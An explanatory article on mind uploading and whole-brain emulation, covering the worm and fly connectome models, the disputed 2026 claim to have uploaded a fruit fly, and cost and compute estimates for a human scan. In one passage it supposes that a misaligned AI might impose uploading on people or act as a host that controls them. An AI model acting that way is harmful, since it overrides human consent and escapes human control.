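# Mind uploading under scarce resources and the confinement of digital populations

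## What mind uploading is and how a population could come to live in software

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain into software. Most technical discussion concerns whole-brain emulation, in which a computer model reproduces a particular brain's structure and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. An upload is a human mind running as such an emulation. Some authors write "em" or "digital person" instead, though EA Forum's *Digital person* notes that the second term also covers the digital descendants of people. Uploads would have no biological body, so they would see, speak and work through a simulated body in a simulated place, or through a robot. They would live only while somebody kept the computers running.

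### A short history

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) traces the idea back to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, and to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants between lives. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized a technical version in his book *Mind Children* (1988). His *After Life* (1989) retells the best-known scene, in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and program, and once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a new body. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist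 Robin Hanson assumed the technology existed and asked how it would affect wages and population. Much of the later writing on upload societies stems from that paper.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the project into separate capabilities and lists what nobody yet knew about each. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same topics in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Both surveys leave out consciousness, identity and ethics almost entirely. Moravec and Hanson mostly assume that the engineering works and consider what life would be like afterwards. Anyone who wants to know how uploads would live has to combine these two bodies of work, which overlap very little.

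### How an emulation differs from an AI trained on data

Both surveys separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation does so by reproducing the internal process behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I its input. A rule f gives the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g gives its output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it starts close to the brain's state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

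No model of a brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Three neurons are enough for chaotic behaviour, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The upload would then do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what the original would have done.

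A language model trained on somebody's diary could, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that even a lifetime of recorded experience would hold too little, since it comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits, whereas a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among some 10^22 possible connections. This counts against a proposal in LessWrong's wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation* to rebuild a person from writings and personality tests. The result might comfort relatives, but by the definition used here it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

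Engineers train an AI system by adjusting it until its outputs are good, whereas the makers of an emulation would copy a mind that already works. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argue that emulation needs a full inventory of the brain's parts and knowledge of how each part changes from moment to moment, but little insight into why the brain as a whole thinks, although somebody must know enough to say which details matter.

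The argument also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the brain's workings can be summarised without loss. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following every atom, but turbulent water can't be simplified in this way. If the brain turned out to resemble turbulent water, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible, or at least severely limited.

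### From a preserved brain to a running mind

The usual proposal has five steps: preserve, scan, reconstruct, model and embody.

Technicians first preserve the brain, normally with chemicals that fix its fine structure in place. Laboratories routinely do this with small samples, but a whole human brain is much larger, and an emulation would tolerate far less damage than ordinary research does.

They then cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. An alternative, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can make out its synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. Both are forms of destructive scanning, which reads the structure of a preserved brain but destroys the original. Scanning a living brain from outside looks much harder. Sandberg and Bostrom consider magnetic resonance imaging the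 only candidate even in principle, and they report that the movement of water in tissue limits it to details of about 7.7 micrometres. The thinnest nerve fibres measure 0.05 micrometres or less. Moravec's surgeon would avoid a sudden break in consciousness, but the procedure still consumes the brain, and anyone with the advanced instruments it requires could scan a dead brain more easily.

In the third step, software aligns the images, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them.

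To run a connectome, modellers need equations for the behaviour of each type of neuron, a strength for every synapse, and update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience so that the brain can learn and remember. Without update rules, an upload might hold a conversation and never remember it. This fourth step looks like the weakest. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that set a synapse's strength, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive and tune the model to those recordings. A brain that is already preserved has no activity to record, so modellers would have to infer its function from its structure. The 2008 roadmap listed this as an open question, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unsolved.

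The last step is to give the model a body and surroundings. Moravec (1992) argues in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that this step is necessary, because people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours and a mind with no senses at all would presumably fare worse. The body could be simple. Holden Karnofsky suggests in the *Digital People FAQ* on his blog, Cold Takes, that talking, reading and typing would go a long way. Hormones and other signals from the body are harder to leave out, because they alter how the brain works.

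Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several ways an emulation could succeed. It could behave like a human brain in general, or recognisably like a particular person, with most of that person's memories and skills. It could also fill the person's social role, have conscious experience, or be a continuation of the person who was scanned. Experiments can in principle check the first two. Sandberg and Bostrom don't examine the other three, though somebody deciding whether to be scanned would most want to know about consciousness and continuation.

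### What follows from being software

An upload's state is data, so a computer can copy it. Branching means making two or more running copies from one mind, which then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson saw early that this would create a legal problem, because courts would have to decide which copies to punish for a crime that one of them committed. Some authors expect related copies to form a superorganism, a group that acts as one agent and whose members accept deletion for the group's sake.

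A stored copy also serves as a backup. If the running version is lost, the host can start the saved one, which Moravec describes as the same person without anything experienced since the copy was made. An upload paused for a thousand years would not feel any time pass. An upload's running speed is its subjective time divided by outside time, so a speed of 1 matches a living brain. Moravec imagines a speed of 1,000, at which an upload would experience about 2.7 years in one outside day.

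Copying, pausing and changing the speed of an upload require no understanding of how its mind works, so they would be possible with the first working upload. Moravec expects his transferred patient to delay the onset of boredom, then to enlarge memory, and eventually to merge recollections with other people. Editing a mind that precisely requires knowing how minds work, which emulation was not supposed to need. Crude editing might come sooner, because an experimenter with a backup can try a change, look at the result and restore the earlier version.

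The host, meaning whoever controls the hardware and software on which uploads run, holds all of these powers, though Moravec writes as if the upload did. The host could be a state, a company, other uploads or an AI system. Karnofsky observes in another Cold Takes post that whoever controlled the server could monitor and control everything about the people in it. Hanson had already noted that a host could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and he thought uploads might prefer artificial skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in.

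### Three routes to an uploaded population

Some people might choose to be uploaded. Moravec's motive was that humans would otherwise watch from the sidelines as machines outgrew them, and backups offer something close to immortality for those who can pay. Hanson expects some volunteers even if the scan destroys the brain. Karnofsky's scenario begins with a few tens of thousands of people who have digital copies made and may then exchange emails with them. This assumes a scan that the original survives, which current methods do not offer. Very few people would need to volunteer for most minds to end up living in software, because uploads who copy themselves and have digital children could soon outnumber everybody else.

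Economic competition could also push people to upload. Hanson argues that an upload willing to work for little would keep copying herself until wages in her trade fell to near the least she would accept, and biological workers in that trade would lose their income. Some of them might then upload in order to compete. Moravec thinks the pressure would continue inside the machine, where a mind with a simulated body would be as clumsy as a deep-sea diver among dolphins. Uploads would be tempted to shed first the body and then their human ways of thinking. Hanson's argument assumes, however, that nobody builds human-level AI first. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours considers emulation likely this century, provided that other forms of AI do not arrive earlier and change the course of events. If other AI does arrive first, employers may have little reason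 to pay for copied humans.

A more powerful party, such as a government, a company or a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend), could also impose uploading. One suggested motive is that uploads could be cheaper to keep than people with bodies. Moravec imagines a stranger variant, in which vast future minds re-create people of the past, without asking them, in such detail that they live again.

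How someone came to be uploaded does not determine how they live afterwards. In Hanson's example, thieves steal a single copy of an upload, and millions of duplicates are then tortured into working as slaves. The duplicates remember choosing to upload, as the original did, but that choice does not protect them.

### Confinement and lock-in

Uploads are confined when they cannot choose to leave their environment, communicate outside it or control the hardware they run on. One of those stolen duplicates, doing accounts on a machine with no network connection, is confined even if the simulated office is pleasant.

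Whether uploads in a simulated environment are confined depends on who holds the network connection, the hardware and the legal rights, not on the simulation itself. In Karnofsky's scenario, uploads live entirely in virtual offices, flats and parks, but they have full legal rights, bank accounts, jobs with outside companies and video calls with biological friends. The server's owner may not significantly alter their surroundings without their consent, and must honour a prepaid contract to keep them running for decades. These uploads are not confined, although the owner may switch them off once the contract lapses. Karnofsky then changes one rule, so that whoever owns a server may run anything on it. Even if the software stayed the same, the uploads would then be at the owner's mercy.

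Lock-in is a state in which one set of values, rulers or institutions has become very hard to change, possibly for good. For example, an uploaded dictator who never ages could replace any official who shows signs of doubt with a copy of that official made a year earlier. 80,000 Hours names stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes for this reason, and Karnofsky notes that generational turnover has been a large source of change so far. Lock-in and confinement can each occur without the other. A later court might free confined people, and a society whose members can leave and return freely might still have a constitution that nobody can amend.

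### The kinds of evidence

No human upload exists, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on the human brain as still at the proof-of-concept stage, so all evidence about uploaded populations is indirect. Experiments on worms, flies, mice and preserved brains test parts of the five-step process. There are engineering estimates of what scanning and running a human brain would require, and surveys of what experts and the public expect or would accept. Philosophical arguments address whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the person who was scanned. Other calculations compare the resources needed to maintain uploads and bodies, and economic models describe how a society of copies might behave. Political and legal analysis covers what hosts could do to uploads, how early uploads might gain and keep control, and which rules could restrain hosts or uploads.

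## Experiments on worms, flies, mice and preserved brains

No laboratory has faithfully emulated any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers have built models that reproduce a few behaviours of worms and flies, and they have mapped far more of the brain's wiring than they had by 2008. The table shows the state of the data for five species, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

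| Species | Neurons | Connectome | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, from about ten animals | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, correction under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million |
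| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | tiny samples from patients |

Mapping will probably stay ahead of recording in large brains. Researchers can slice and image dead tissue for years, but they can record neurons only in a living animal, usually for minutes or hours and often with its head clamped.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons through printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. They assembled the connectome from five animals and counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles.

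Cogburn and Beck Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, treat the worm as the best argument against uploading. They reason that if structure were enough to reproduce behaviour, somebody would have simulated the worm long ago. Since nobody has, they consider simulating 86 billion human neurons a fantasy.

Experiments on the worm provide evidence against the idea that a wiring diagram alone determines what a nervous system does. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, a family of such chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm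 that includes them.

The inference from these failures to impossibility is much weaker. Modellers have never had most of the other data they need, such as the electrical properties of most of the worm's neurons or the strengths of its synapses, so their failures can't show that a model with this information would fail too. Cogburn and Beck Cogburn also say that all hermaphrodite worms have the same neural layout. Later connectomes contradict this at the level of synapses, where 40 to 50 per cent of connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

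OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, from the channels that carry electric current through a neuron's membrane up to the movement of the body. Electrode recordings existed for only a few of those channels, so the team borrowed values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the team described in 2018, its neurons controlled the body without receiving feedback from it. The team had yet to make the worm follow a scent, seek a preferred temperature or learn, which were all future goals.

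Zhao and colleagues closed that loop in 2024 with BAAIWorm, which reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and parts of its body model. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards it, much as a real worm does. Deleting the model's synapses or gap junctions impaired its forward movement, so that movement depends partly on the wiring.

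Zhao and colleagues set the strengths of those synapses with an optimisation program rather than measuring them in a worm. The program adjusted them until the simulated neurons rose and fell together in roughly the pattern seen in recordings, with a mean squared error of 0.076. Many other settings might fit the data equally well. They checked only five neurons individually against electrode recordings. BAAIWorm also lacks more than half of the worm's neurons and has been shown to perform only one kind of movement.

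In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating each of the worm's neurons in turn and measuring how it converts input to output. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. Until somebody does it, the worm is weak evidence about whether emulation can work. It does show that researchers can have a connectome for a long time and still not know how the animal works.

### The fly's connectome and the model by Shiu and colleagues

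The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* navigates, courts and forms long-term memories. FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and volunteers, completed a connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons. Software found about 130 million synapses in images of the brain, and 54.5 million of these join two of the reconstructed neurons.

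Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map, with about 127,400 neurons, into a running model. They gave every neuron the same simple equations. Neuron i has a voltage vᵢ and a pool of recent input gᵢ:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value V_rest, −52 millivolts, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The input pool fades faster, over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. Whenever another neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by an amount w, the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. The jump is positive if j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. When vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i fires and resets.

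Shiu and colleagues set only one value themselves, 0.275. The wiring came from FlyWire, the signs from software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter, and the remaining constants from earlier studies. The values of w don't change while the model runs, so the model cannot learn.

The team began with feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one simulation out of 100, so the model's success depended on the fly's actual wiring.

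The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but four had some effect. The model was thus right in 95 per cent of cases, but this figure overstates its skill, because predicting no effect every time would have been right in 87 per cent.

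A more impressive prediction concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had linked to the attraction of low salt. In the model, these neurons unexpectedly suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both results. The model also identified the main neurons already known to make a fly groom its antennae. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding the screen of 106 cell types.

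Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the model cannot show what happens when one neuron releases another from constant inhibition. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why its prediction about a cell type named Phantom was wrong. The model also failed to predict the importance of Usnea, a cell type that appears to rely on neuropeptides.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

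On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video released shortly before showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating, with a display of flickering neurons beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) said that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and needed only the neural connections, their weights, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and a simple neuron model.

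The percentage matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' model, which had no body. If Andregg took the figure from there, it is the share of that model's predictions that were correct, mostly about which neurons respond or which ones make a fly extend its proboscis. It would not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains the system much more cautiously than the announcement did. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few output neurons, including two for steering, one for walking speed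 and MN9 for feeding, and passes their signals to controllers that move the body.

Those controllers had already learned to walk like a fly by imitating recordings. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and Eon used a handful. Its team also set by hand how strongly a stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how much a given output changes movements, such as the speed of a turn. A separate model of the visual system runs alongside, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Eon says plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

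Most of the criticism is that the brain model contributes little to the virtual fly's behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the announcement, points out that a real fly turns commands such as "walk forward" into leg movements with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, none of which Eon simulated. A short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the same objection, with a random signal rather than a script replacing the brain. The virtual fly described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports the point, since it walks and flies under the control of a network trained on fly movements.

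Eon could answer part of this objection by running the same body with shuffled wiring, a control that Shiu and colleagues ran without a body. If the fly still found its food, the connectome would not explain its success. Eon does not report this control in its explanation.

The critics included Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, who said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), discloses that Shiu, a co-author who worked on the virtual fly, holds equity in Eon.

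Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. That may be a reasonable way to think about emulation, but by this standard Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Eon's achievement was to connect existing brain and body models in a loop, and it claimed little more than that in its own explanation.

### Zebrafish, mice and simulations at human scale

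The zebrafish larva may be the best animal for a full test, because its brain is transparent and researchers can watch most of its neurons at work under a microscope. Several groups have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to show synapses, but people are still correcting the automatic tracing. Existing models mostly cover single circuits. One uses connectome data to predict how the larva's brain holds its eyes steady, and another, with a simulated body, reproduces how the larva swims along with a moving scene. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported an estimate that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away.

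The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue comes from the MICrONS consortium, which in 2025 published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, though people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Before cutting the tissue, the consortium recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron's activity with its connections, which is rare in any species and isn't possible with FlyWire.

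Models of the mouse brain still cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute cites a model of about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, roughly 0.3 per cent of the brain. Eon nevertheless wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a news report from March 2026, treats that timeline with open disbelief.

Earlier promises give some reason for that disbelief. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that a simulation of the entire human brain would be possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The team had no connectome for that tissue, so it used rules about the shapes and types of cells to decide which ones should connect. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to launch, ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced brain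 atlases and research software, but no working simulation of an entire human brain.

A group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. The group estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one member's brain, but such scans cannot show individual neurons or synapses. They also limited each neuron to 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, so even a perfect wiring diagram would not have let them reproduce that person's brain. Engineers can therefore learn about computing power from the simulation, but not about whether the person's memories could survive in software.

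### What preservation experiments have measured

All these connectomes come from chemically fixed tissue, so Shiu and colleagues' results show that fixation preserves enough of a fly's wiring to predict parts of its feeding behaviour. Preserving a human brain raises problems that the fly experiments do not address, because it has more than 20 million times the volume of a fly's and might have to wait decades for a scan.

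In *Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, McIntyre and Fahy (2015) tested a possible way to preserve the brain's structure. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels of rabbit and pig brains. Over several hours they added ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, until it reached a concentration of 65 per cent. They then cooled the brains to −135 °C, which turned the tissue into a glass without forming ice crystals that would tear it. After rewarming the brains, they examined samples from many regions with electron microscopes. In both species they could follow the branches of neurons and see the synapses clearly.

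These measurements concern structure, since nobody can revive a glutaraldehyde-fixed rabbit and test what it remembers. In 2015, Vita-More and Barranco could test memory in worms because they cooled the animals without fixing them. Worms that had learned a smell as larvae still responded to it after being cooled to a glassy state and revived. That experiment tested memory through the behavior of living worms, but an upload would require reading the memory out of images, which is much harder to demonstrate.

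Nectome, a start-up that planned to offer aldehyde-based preservation to dying people, first promoted it as a route to uploading. Cogburn and Beck Cogburn note that by 2025 the company had turned to the more modest goal of memory research. Researchers disagree about how likely such preservation is to keep a person's memories, and better images of synapses won't settle the question unless someone also shows what those synapses store.

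### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues list what a model needs to count as a candidate. It must include nearly all of the brain's neurons and an accurate connectome, distinguish between cell types, use at least simple spiking neurons, and run at a time resolution fine enough to follow single spikes. These requirements concern how the model is built. Showing that it matches a particular animal would take four tests of increasing difficulty.

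To test a model against neural activity, the experimenter records an animal's neurons, fits the model to part of the recording and checks how well it predicts the rest. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and their networks predicted about 20 to 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each. They estimated that predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. But they used ordinary artificial neural networks with no connectome, so a model can do well on this test without being an emulation.

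In a better version of the test, the experimenter silences the same neuron in the animal's brain and in the model, then checks whether both change in the same way. Shiu and colleagues' model has passed a crude form of this test. It predicted that silencing any of six neuron types would make flies respond less to water, and five of the six did have this effect. Nobody has shown a match across a whole brain. A full comparison would require recording at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, which no laboratory has yet done.

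In a behavioural test, the model controls a body in situations its makers did not prepare for. A real fly's response changes with hunger, mating and what happened a minute earlier, so a convincing fly model would have to show the same changes. Its makers would also need to show that random wiring does worse in the same body. Worm and fly models have reproduced single behaviours such as crawling, moving towards a chemical and extending the proboscis, but none has passed the test in general.

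The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on standards for brain emulation, wants testers to check a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Flies, for instance, have a ring of neurons in which a peak of activity tracks the direction the animal is facing. A model fly might walk convincingly without this peak, but it would then be producing the behaviour by a different mechanism from the real fly's.

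To test learning, the experimenter gives the animal and the model the same training, such as repeatedly pairing a smell with a shock, and checks whether both avoid the smell the next day. No whole-brain model has passed this test. The fly models of Shiu and colleagues and of Eon could not pass it because nothing in them stores the experience.

To test whether a scan preserves a memory specific to one animal, a laboratory could train one fly to avoid smell A and another to avoid smell B, then preserve and scan both. A separate team, which doesn't know which fly learned what, would build a model of each. If the models consistently avoided the right smells across many pairs of flies, then the scans captured something that the individual flies had learned. No laboratory has done this experiment. It matters most for uploading because a person who pays for a scan wants their own memories to survive.

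### Why fixed synapses are not enough

Over a few seconds, a fly brain whose synapses cannot change may behave just like one whose synapses can. A fly with either brain extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The two differ only once experience should have altered the response, and the successful tests of fly models ended long before then. Those tests therefore give no information about the rules by which synapses change, and an upload would need these rules to form lasting new memories.

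The same tests provide even less evidence about personality. Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's brain and compared it with the behaviour of other flies. The comparison worked because flies share most of the circuits for feeding and grooming, so the results cannot show whether the model preserved anything specific to the scanned fly.

The parts of the brain that differ between individuals are harder to model accurately. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with an earlier partial map from another fly. Strong connections were largely stable, but their exact weights varied surprisingly widely. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire brain as in the other fly. A model could therefore score well on feeding even if it averaged out much of what makes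 a fly an individual.

An upload might tolerate a good deal of error. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and that brains evolved in much noisier conditions. Another replies that rounding errors are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a signalling pathway changes the whole brain at once. An oral dose of about 100 micrograms of LSD is enough to alter a person's experience drastically, even though very little of it reaches the brain.

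The reply seems stronger on present evidence. Signals outside the synapses explain much of the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its activity, and neuropeptides probably explain the fly model's failure with Usnea. Nobody yet knows how many such omissions a human upload could survive, or whether its friends would notice the difference before the upload itself did.

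## Engineering estimates of scanning and running a human brain

Nobody knows how much biological detail a human upload would need, but engineers can choose a level of detail and estimate the resources needed to scan and run a brain at that level. With current equipment, a scan would take one electron microscope about 190,000 years, and one upload would need between 10,000 and 40,000 AI chips. A few uncertain inputs could change both figures greatly, and neither includes the work of discovering the update rules.

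### Imaging the tissue

The gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or 15 per cent of the total that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression methods can already shrink such images 128-fold, to about 19 exabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could probably store.

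The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They capture up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, so twenty could finish in four years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would take one microscope about 190,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite another estimate of similar size, 30,000 microscopes working for a decade.

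In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, according to Maximilian Schons's essay for Asimov Press. If the cost rises in proportion to volume, imaging a human brain would cost roughly $500 billion to $700 billion.

Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper because it uses ordinary light microscopes. LICONN, a version published in 2025, resolves details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, but takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years and a human brain about 890,000. However, the LICONN team used a standard microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues see faster optics as the obvious next step. If optics fifty times faster reached the same resolution, a human brain would take about 18,000 microscope-years. At an assumed $250,000 per microscope,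 the instruments for a one-year scan would cost about $4.5 billion, not counting labour, chemicals and storage.

Nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain. A brain expanded sixteenfold in each direction would become about five cubic metres of gel. Technicians would have to process it in many small blocks while keeping track of the fibres that cross between blocks. Fluorescent labels could then show which proteins each synapse contains, whereas electron microscopes show little besides shape. But technicians would have to choose the labels in advance, and if another protein later turned out to matter, there might be no usable tissue left to check.

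### Tracing the neurons

At 2023 prices, proofreading, or correcting the software's tracing errors, would have cost far more than the imaging. The Wellcome Trust expected it to add $7 billion to $21 billion to the cost of mapping a mouse brain. In an imaged cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

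The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and branch more, and correcting just the nearby branches of one cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In 2025 Google Research reported that its tracing software, PATHFINDER, increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. If human tissue allowed the same improvement, the cost per neuron would fall to about $5 and the total for a human brain to about $400 billion.

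That total is probably too high, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few branches. But Schons calculates that for a human connectome to cost $1 billion, each neuron would have to cost one cent, including imaging.

The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to avoid most proofreading by giving each neuron its own combination of marker proteins. Software could then match two pieces of the same cell even if the fibre between them were lost. A virus delivers the genes for these markers, but neurons in a chemically preserved brain cannot make the proteins. Someone who wanted this kind of scan would therefore need gene therapy while alive, and the best viruses now reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

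Many specialists expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon. Schons assumes it will, and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But imaging time depends on volume, and the volume ratio is more than twice as large.

### From synapses to operations per second

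A program can run a brain model by advancing it in small steps of time, typically 0.1 milliseconds, and updating every neuron and synapse at each step. Suppose the brain has N neurons and S synapses, that updating one neuron takes b arithmetic operations and one synapse takes a, and that each step lasts h seconds. The number of operations per second, R, is then:

R = (aS + bN) / h

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two reference cases. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point with a voltage, much as in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, and each incoming spike produces a current that rises and fades. In the more detailed case, each neuron has five connected compartments, with equations for the ion channels that open and close in its membrane. The synapses in this case weaken during rapid firing and recover within seconds. Neither case includes long-term changes in the synapses,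 so neither emulation could form new memories.

For the detailed case, one can take b as about 350 operations per neuron per step, within the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron. A synapse of this kind has about three changing quantities, and updating them takes roughly eight operations. With 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps per second, the neurons need 3 × 10^17 operations per second and the synapses 1.4 × 10^19. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

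Schons assumes simpler neurons but gives a similar figure of about 10^19. The choice of neuron model hardly matters because synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, so the number of synapses is a more important uncertainty. The most precise count, 164 trillion plus or minus 17 per cent, covers only the neocortex, and estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

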